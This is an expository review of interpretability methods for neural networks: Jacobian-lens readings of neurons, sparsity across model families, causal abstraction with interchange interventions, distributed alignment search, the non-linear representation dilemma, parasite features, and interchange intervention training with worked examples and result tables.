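The 95% is the least impressive of these results because it is easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah. Heap and colleagues also found that labels could predict activations almost as well in many networks with random weights. The second test is better evidence of faithfulness because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. But it covers only strong activations, and even for those, the description fails to recover about a quarter of the repairable effect.

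### Reading what a neuron contributes

Most descriptions of a neuron start from the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the model's output. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

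A language model keeps a vector called the residual stream at each position in the text. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and after the last layer the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each possible next token. A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a \cdot w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. To know what the neuron contributes, one needs to know how adding $w$ at that layer changes the words the model then produces.

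The simplest method, the logit lens, multiplies the vector by $W_U$ straight away, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well near the end of the model and worse further back. The J-lens estimates what those layers do, in three steps:

1. Take a prompt, a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$, and calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream there would change the final residual stream at $t$ and at each later position $t'$. The result is a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian.
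2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts to get one matrix for the layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

3. Multiply the vector of interest $h$ by $J_\ell$, rescale it, apply $W_U$ and rank the tokens by score:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\right)$$

The result is a list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging matters because a vector's effect in a single prompt depends partly on what the model is doing with it there.

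Because the lens measures average effects, researchers can check its readings by intervening on the model. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Replacing the soccer direction with the one for rugby made the model answer "Rugby". The lens can also reveal intermediate steps that never appear in the output. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

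The words on the list describe only part of the model's internal state. The component the J-lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. For the concepts the researchers tested, its median share of the concept's vector was 6–7%. That small part had most of the influence on what the model could report. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder. The lens can also express only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) trace some of the noise to positions with erratic derivatives. Their improved version estimates a separate Jacobian for each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

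Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to the output vectors of neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the Gospels. The answers were John the Ripper and the evangelist John, and in both cases the neuron pushed the model towards saying "John". An automatic description based on when the neuron was active did not mention the name.

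They used this approach to revisit three objections to studying neurons. The first was that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The same neuron may still contribute different things on different occasions, so this result does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. They could also have missed a second concept if it had no single-token name.

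The second objection is that a model represents the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is in slight tension with the reason for using the J-lens, which is to correct for changes between layers, although Gurnee and colleagues also found the uncorrected logit lens useful in practice.

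The third objection was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they are, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still read them.

Even if neurons are fairly clean, the residual stream that connects them could still be in superposition. The J-lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, far more directions than the stream has dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues found that no more than about 25 were meaningfully active at a time. The toy networks stored rarely active features in overlapping directions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, similarly considers the layers of neurons fairly tractable already but expects attention and the residual stream to need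 different tools.

### Bigger models and harder text

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, but fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In every family of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

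| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's figure also leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that the researchers left intact. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. The model is still sparse, but less so than Goodfire's figure suggests.

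Expert neurons are also harder to assess because they process only the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective on those tokens, but looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

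The choice of text matters for the same reason. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that people want interpretability mainly to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes trying the methods on gibberish, jailbreak prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that an explanation should help you predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would. A description such as "Colorado" may fail that test on a page about Colorado. The John neuron does better, because nothing in a question about password crackers suggests a connection with the Gospels.

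### From a named neuron to an explained answer

Critics of Cammarata's essay have mostly objected that he concludes too much from readable neurons. *Media Monitor* relays three responses from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

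Potts's complaint was fairer in October, before the two November studies, than it is now. Hilton's figure is hard to assess because there is no agreed unit for measuring a network's inner workings. It need not conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of how the neurons work together.

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and even if each had a correct one-sentence description, the descriptions would fill several thousand pages. That count overstates what an explanation requires, because the test keeps the most active neurons whether or not they affect the answer. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. But someone still has to find the relevant neurons for each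 answer and show how they combine. When the model recalls a fact along several paths at once, knowing that every neuron involved is related to the fact is not enough to determine which of them the answer depended on.

Some steps may not appear as words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens readings. It appeared only when they asked which part of speech would come next. Claude was using the part of speech in both cases, so a list of readable concepts can omit something the answer depends on.

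Partial readings of a network can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards uses like these. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, and now gives more weight to work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. A monitor for such misbehaviour can succeed by recognising a few warning signs, but to explain why a model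 gave one answer and not another, researchers also need to know how the network's parts connect and to test their explanation against the network.

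## Testing whether a network follows a causal model

A causal model can explain how a network reaches its answers, with one variable for each step. Matching the network's outputs is a weak test of such a model, because many different sequences of steps lead to the same answers. In the stricter test set by the theory of causal abstraction, researchers change a step in the causal model and the matching part of the network, and the two must still agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network.

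### Swapping one step between two inputs

The Stanford AI Lab introduces the test with a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think it adds the first two to get a running total, then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, this causal model has a running total of 4 and an output of 9. For 4, 5, 6, the running total is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the model on 1, 3, 5 but replace its running total with the 9 from the other input, it outputs 14. Now suppose we think a particular neuron holds the running total. We run the network on 1, 3, 5, give that neuron the activation it had on 4, 5, 6, and see whether the network outputs 14 too.

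This is an interchange intervention. The input we are running is the base, $b$, and the input that supplies the replacement is the source, $s$. Let $V$ be a variable in the causal model $A$, and let $L$ be the part of the network $N$ that we think represents it. For this variable, the causal model abstracts the network if

$$N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$$

for every base and source. The left side is the network's output on $b$ after we set $L$ to its value on $s$, and the right side is the causal model's output after the same swap. Trained networks rarely pass for every pair, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs in a test set $D$ that agree:

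$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores about 0.5.

### Two matching pairs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, applied the test to hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four items, $w, x, y, z$. The output is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false if only one does. The natural causal model has two intermediate variables:

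$$V_1 = (w = x) \qquad V_2 = (y = z) \qquad \text{output} = (V_1 = V_2)$$

If the base input is A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is false. If the source input is D, E, F, F, only the second pair matches, so the output is again false. Replacing the base's $V_1$ with the source's makes both variables false and therefore equal, so the output becomes true. A network that follows this causal model must also output "true" after the swap, and it cannot do so by copying the source's output, because each input on its own gives "false".

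Other causal models also solve the task. One stores only the first item and makes all the comparisons in a single final step. It gives the same output as the first model on every ordinary input, but a swap with the same base and D, D, E, F as the source distinguishes them. In the first model, $V_1$ is true for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the output stays false. In the second, the swap replaces the first A with D, so neither pair matches and the output becomes true.

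### Finding the directions that stand for a variable

Researchers still have to find the part of the network that represents each variable, and it need not be a set of whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network of two neurons that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, its neurons are

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

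and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose we guess that $h_1$ represents the first input, and test this with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). After the swap, the causal model has two true inputs and outputs "true". In the network, $h_1$ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and fails the test. The network does contain both variables, but each is spread over both neurons. If we first rotate the pair of activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$, and swapping the first of them gives "true".

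Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. If a layer's activations are $h_b$ on the base and $h_s$ on the source, the method replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R h_b + P_1 R h_s\right)$$

Here $R$ rotates the activations into new coordinates, $P_1$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable, $P_0$ keeps only the others, and $R^{-1}$ rotates the result back so that the network can continue from it. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, but not the network's weights, so that the network's outputs after swaps match the causal model's as often as possible. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, a function that matches parts of a network's state to the variables they stand for.

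On hierarchical equality, the model with two variables scored 1.00 in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. No alignment to whole neurons scored above 0.73, and the model that stores the first item never scored above 0.55. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to train the rotation. Geiger and colleagues also found that the directions for "the first two match" did not store the identity of the first item.

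The same check changed the conclusion in their second experiment, which used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A causal model with one variable for negation and another for "the first word entails the second" scored a perfect 1.00. But a further rotation split the entailment directions almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT was storing the two words side by side, not the relation between them, so even a perfect score did not guarantee that the researchers had named the variable correctly.

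### Scaling up to Alpaca

In the original method, researchers had to choose how many dimensions to give each variable, and trying every size is too slow for a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size part of what the search learns. This allowed them to study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. They told it to say yes only if an amount of money lay between two limits, and proposed four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

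| Intermediate variable | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits together, as one interval | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

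Alpaca got 85% of the answers right, so the first two models scored about as high as they could. The two models are also compatible, because the first is the second with one variable left out. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the amount against each limit separately.

This was an early test of whether a general-purpose network follows a causal model on a task nobody had trained it for. But the task was narrow enough for the researchers to list four plausible solutions in advance. The result does not show how Alpaca does anything else, and a fifth causal model might have scored as well as the best two.

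Researchers still use the basic method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to Llama's reasoning about cyclic concepts and concludes that the model relies on base-10 addition. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a way to diagnose and improve causal models of language models, using classifiers that read features from sparse autoencoders.

### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

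The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. There is also some reason to allow curved maps, since language models seem to represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any network then matches any algorithm for its task perfectly, under five assumptions:

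- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Sutter and colleagues proved that this is almost certain for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random and have unlimited precision.
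- In every layer, each possible output has some state of activations that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For each layer, it starts with the states the layer can reach before anyone swaps anything in it. There are countably many of these states, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so we can choose a map under which any two states differ in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, and with it the value of every variable so far.

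A swap combines one coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. Usually no single input produces this combination, but it still identifies the source's variable and the base's other variables, which together determine what the algorithm should output.

The map must then turn the combination back into activations. Since no ordinary input uses this combination, we can choose which activations it becomes. By the third assumption, at least one state makes the network give the output that the algorithm requires. There are uncountably many such states, and all the possible swaps use up only countably many, so we can always map the combination to an unused one.

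Such a map works like an enormous lookup table. In the example with A, A, B, C, it would map the swapped coordinates to a state that happens to make the network output "true", whether or not the network ever compares pairs. A rotation cannot do this because it applies the same matrix to every state and so cannot map each one independently.

### Perfect scores on random networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. On hierarchical equality, rotations reproduced the earlier finding that the two match variables are easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex map still scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

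They then tested language models on indirect object identification. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi, describes Kristi giving something away, and stops just before the recipient's name. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models could not do the task at all, so the experiment succeeded even where the theorem's fifth assumption was false.

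The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end. Simpler maps also caught up gradually on hierarchical equality. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to read and change, which a complex map's perfect score would not show.

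In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used interchange interventions to train a network to follow one of two algorithms for a logic task. With a linear map, the algorithm it was trained to follow scored almost perfectly and the other scored about 0.75. With a non-linear map, the two scores were almost equal, so the test could no longer show which algorithm the network had learned.

The causal model that stores the first item stayed near 50% on hierarchical equality even with non-linear maps. This search probably failed because the maps were too small, since they could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million. So researchers cannot always find the theorem's lookup table in practice, though several of the maps they did find were just as uninformative.

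### Three ways to limit the map

Testing on new inputs should reveal whether a map has memorised its answers. The scores above came from examples outside the training set, but in the language task the same names appeared in both sets. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names absent from the training set, they could not find a working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the trained model contained something general that the random one lacked. It also shows that an ordinary split between training and test data can fail to detect memorisation if the test inputs share details, such as names, that the map could have memorised.

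Another option is to penalize maps for complexity. Researchers debated the same idea for probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, but they never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Plotting the score for maps of increasing complexity at least shows the trade-off. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to trust the linear map but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

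The simplest option is to allow only linear maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does this partly because of Sutter and colleagues' result, and partly because researchers can compare the size of a linear edit with that of the changes ordinary swaps produce. However, a linear map may miss a variable that the network represents on a curve, while an unrestricted map can find structure anywhere, which is the dilemma that the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper refers to.

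### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Even a rotation can give a misleading result. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some feature of the input, but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but changing it would change the output. Suppose distributed alignment search chooses the diagonal direction halfway between them. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), replacing the base's component along the diagonal with the source's gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1. The network therefore appears to use the feature, although in normal operation the feature doesn't affect the second coordinate.

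Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it an interpretability illusion. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Makelov's group considered such explanations unfaithful because they rely on a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. Swapping a real feature can therefore change an ignored direction too, and this alone does not make it an illusion. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, is an author of both the Makelov paper and the Wu reply.

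The reply is right that using an ignored direction does not prove an explanation false, but it does not give researchers a way to recognise false explanations. In the two-coordinate example, the explanation is wrong because the swap creates a connection that the network never makes without it, and the score cannot detect this.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that the network does use, but for something else. In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on its gender. Sutter and colleagues tested a causal model in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In Pythia-1b, they found an alignment map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb as the causal model predicts. The map had combined a direction that distinguishes "man" from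 "woman" with an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

They call the result a parasite feature and prove that a linear map can always create one if two conditions hold. One direction must clearly separate the inputs into two groups, and another must steer the output strongly enough compared with the spread within each group. The two directions can be at right angles. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In the experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions was enough, while rotations alone worked much worse.

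The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis than the one about gender. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 because 7 + 4 is more than 9. An earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that language models have a variable for this carry. If they do, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well on held-out problems.

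Sutter and colleagues then examined the two dimensions that the map had selected. They moved the model's state to points all over this plane and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. They also examined subject-verb agreement in number, a feature that Pythia really uses. For this feature, the two diagonals were not at right angles, and each group of prompts already lay in the region that produced its own answer.

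Removing the two dimensions altogether lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this does not prove that the intact model makes no use of those dimensions, but Llama evidently did not need them to add. The map could also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no theory of carrying would predict.

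These results weaken the case for relying on linear maps or held-out inputs alone. A parasite feature can work on new inputs because it uses a real difference between inputs and a real means of changing the output, rather than memorised examples. Deciding whether a feature is parasitic also requires judging whether its two directions are causally unrelated. Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of "causally unrelated", only conditions they think are usually sufficient.

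### What a high score supports

A high score shows that researchers can use that map to control the output as the causal model predicts, on inputs like those they tested. This is more than a probe can show, and it may be enough to steer a model. A high score does not show that the causal model is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues found many that fitted equally well, even in tiny networks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

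A low score is also ambiguous, because the causal model may be wrong or the search may have missed the right alignment. The search over whole neurons missed it in the network that computes "and".

We should therefore want more evidence before concluding that a network reasons in a certain way. The map should be simple, and it should fail on a network with random weights. It should work on inputs that differ from its training data in some important way, and rival causal models should score lower. Removing the directions it uses should damage the network's performance on the task, unless another part of the network can take over. The map for the carry in Llama did well on held-out problems but failed this last test.

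Testing each behaviour takes considerable work and requires a causal model to start with. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes that researchers usually have to specify the whole causal model first, even though the score depends only on that model's outputs after each swap. To test a domain-general network, they would need a new causal model for almost every kind of question.

Much of the uncertainty comes from searching for the alignment after training, because a flexible map can supply structure that the network lacks. A designer could instead decide before training which neurons should represent which variable, and train the network to pass the swap tests at those neurons. The designer would then not need to search for a map, so a high score could not come from one.

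## Training a network to follow a given causal model

Interchange intervention training adjusts a network's weights until chosen parts of it pass the swap tests for a causal model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* to make networks easier to explain and to help them handle situations missing from their training data.

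### Turning the test into a training signal

The method has five steps:

1. Write a causal model that solves the task.
2. Assign each variable of interest to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer.
3. Pick a base input, a source input and one of the variables, and make the swap in the causal model. Its output is the target.
4. Make the matching swap in the network.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the target, then repeat with another pair.

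For a variable $V$ assigned to a part $L$, the loss is

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\left(A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b),\; N^{\theta}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)\right)$$

where $A$ is the causal model and $N^{\theta}$ is the network with weights $\theta$. To find out how each weight contributed to the error, the training algorithm works backwards from the output. When it reaches the swapped activations, it continues into the source run, which produced them, as well as through the rest of the base run. Weights before the swap can therefore receive two corrections at once.

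Suppose the loss for each pair is never negative and is zero only if the two outputs match. If the total loss over every pair of inputs is zero, the outputs match for every swap, which is exactly what causal abstraction requires for that variable. In real training, researchers can only use a sample of pairs, and the usual loss functions stay above zero even when the answer is right, because they keep falling as the network becomes more confident. In practice, the evidence is the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs, and *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the match only on the pairs tested.

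### An AND gate with hidden faults

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and its two neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is above zero. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.05. For the other three input pairs it is negative, so the network is always right.

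The causal model copies each input into its own variable, $V_1$ or $V_2$, and outputs "true" if both are true. The designers want $h_1$ to represent $V_1$ and $h_2$ to represent $V_2$. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, there are 32 possible swaps.

Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap $V_1$. The causal model now has two true variables and outputs "true". In the network, $h_1$ takes its value from the source, 0.45, while $h_2$ keeps its value from the base, 0.5. The sum is

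$$0.45 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.05$$

so the network outputs "false". One other swap fails by the same amount, and four more give a sum of exactly zero, which also counts as "false". The network therefore agrees with the causal model on 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%. No ordinary input produces the state (0.45, 0.5), so checking the network's answers would never expose this fault.

A single training update on the failing swap is enough to fix all six. It increases each weight in proportion to its effect on the sum. The weight of 0.45 rises to 0.5012, the weight of 0.5 to 0.5512, and the constant −1 to −0.9488. The network also multiplies each neuron by an output weight, which starts at 1, and these rise to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The same swap now gives

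$$1.0231 \times 0.5012 + 1.0256 \times 0.5512 - 0.9488 \approx 0.13$$

and the network outputs "true". The two weights of 0.05 do not change, because each multiplied an input of 0 in this swap. Each neuron therefore still responds slightly to the other input. A perfect score requires every swap to fall on the right side of the threshold, but it does not require the neurons to separate the variables cleanly.

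### Digits that point to other digits

The first full experiment used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network had to name: the top-right digit for 0 to 3, the bottom-left for 4 to 6, and the bottom-right for 7 to 9. In training, the network never saw a 1, 2 or 3 at top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at bottom right. The test used these missing combinations.

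The causal model has a variable for each of the four digits, and Geiger and colleagues assigned each variable to a quadrant of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network. They compared the method with two other ways to use the same causal model. Multi-task training adds small classifiers that predict each variable from its assigned quadrant of the layer, and uses their errors to update the network. Data augmentation pastes a quadrant of one image into another and uses the causal model to label the result.

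| Training | Correct answers on test (%) | Interchange accuracy on test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| The same, plus multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| The same, without typed variables | 0.09 | 16.88 |

The last row shows how much depended on allowing swaps between positions. Geiger and colleagues allowed them by treating the four variables as the same type, since each holds a digit. The activations for a 2 at bottom left could then replace those for the digit at top right, where the network had never seen a 2. Without typing, swaps only move activations between matching positions, so they never create the missing combinations.

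Data augmentation also creates new training examples, but by moving pieces of images instead of activations. It is therefore the fairest comparison. Interchange intervention training beats it by about three percentage points, a much smaller lead than it has over standard training. The standard network also scored 88.80% for interchange accuracy on its training data. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to convolution, which keeps information near its original place in the image, so the architecture already provided much of the structure.

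### Commands and sentences

In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network receives a grid of coloured shapes and a command such as "walk to the small red circle", and has to produce the right sequence of moves. The causal model's variables are the target's size, colour and shape, and its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. Four tests each used something missing from training, and an answer counted only if every move was correct:

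| Test | Standard (%) | Multi-task (%) | Interchange training (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel colour (yellow squares) | 55.98 | 76.91 | 74.12 | 80.37 |
| Novel size (small cylinders) | 41.67 | 39.46 | 65.65 | 74.84 |
| Novel direction (targets to the south-west) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 14.72 |
| Novel length (11 to 13 moves) | 5.72 | 9.05 | 10.20 | 25.82 |

The network did poorly on direction even though the causal model handles it correctly. In principle, swaps could even supply the missing cases. If the base has a target to the north-west and the source has one to the south-east, swapping the vertical distance makes the causal model output a route to the south-west. Yet the best network reached an interchange accuracy of only 11.79% on these inputs. Using the causal model to explain the network's moves would usually be wrong here, although it works fairly well for new colours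 and sizes.

In the third task, MQNLI, the network must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model first computes the relation between the two verb phrases (here, eating stale bread happily entails eating bread), then uses it to compute the relation between the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues assigned the variable for the verb-phrase relation to BERT's activations above the verb in the first sentence.

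When they placed the variable in layer 6 or later, both accuracy and interchange accuracy came close to 100%. Data augmentation also led to perfect answers, but interchange accuracy was very low, so correct behaviour did not come with the intended internal structure. The low score doesn't prove that the augmented network ignored the relation between the phrases, because they tested only the location chosen for the variable. But if designers don't specify where a network should represent a variable, the network may represent it anywhere, and the designers must again search for it.

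### What the unassigned parts do

The original training method swaps only the parts of the network assigned to variables. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that other parts can take over some of the computation. Their example is a causal model that computes $3x + 2$ and a network with three nodes, of which only one belongs to the circuit. Suppose the assigned node holds $3x$, the other two hold $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three to 2. The extra nodes cancel, so the network gives the right answer and passes every swap of the assigned node. But swapping just one of the extra nodes changes the output, and the causal model does not explain why.

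Their stricter version of the method adds a second loss. For any unassigned part $U$, a swap must leave the right answer for the base, $y_b$, unchanged:

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\left(y_b,\; N^{\theta}_{U \leftarrow U(s)}(b)\right)$$

Gupta and colleagues trained networks on 16 small algorithmic tasks, using both the original method and the stricter one. With the original method, nodes outside the intended circuit often affected the output even though interchange accuracy was 100%, so a perfect score on that test does not rule out a seriously incomplete explanation. The stricter training largely removed these effects.

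The stricter training keeps unassigned parts from changing the output on inputs from the task, but not necessarily on other inputs. Gupta and colleagues also tried interventions that they had not used in training. Only nodes in the circuit mattered when they replaced a node's activations with their average, but some nodes outside it also mattered when they used zeros instead. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely right, but add that researchers generally consider replacing activations with zeros unreliable.

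The resulting collection contains 86 very small transformers with known circuits, so researchers can check whether circuit-finding tools give the right answer. On these networks, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, though an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had shown little difference. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores. This may be unusual, and it may have put tools that rely on gradients at a disadvantage.

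### A simulator as the causal model

Most of these causal models describe toy problems that have an exact solution. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) tried a harder case, using an existing simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as the causal model. They trained a network to predict blood glucose 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. The simulator tracks 13 quantities, such as glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver. The network had one module for each quantity, and in the main version the connections between modules followed the connections between quantities.

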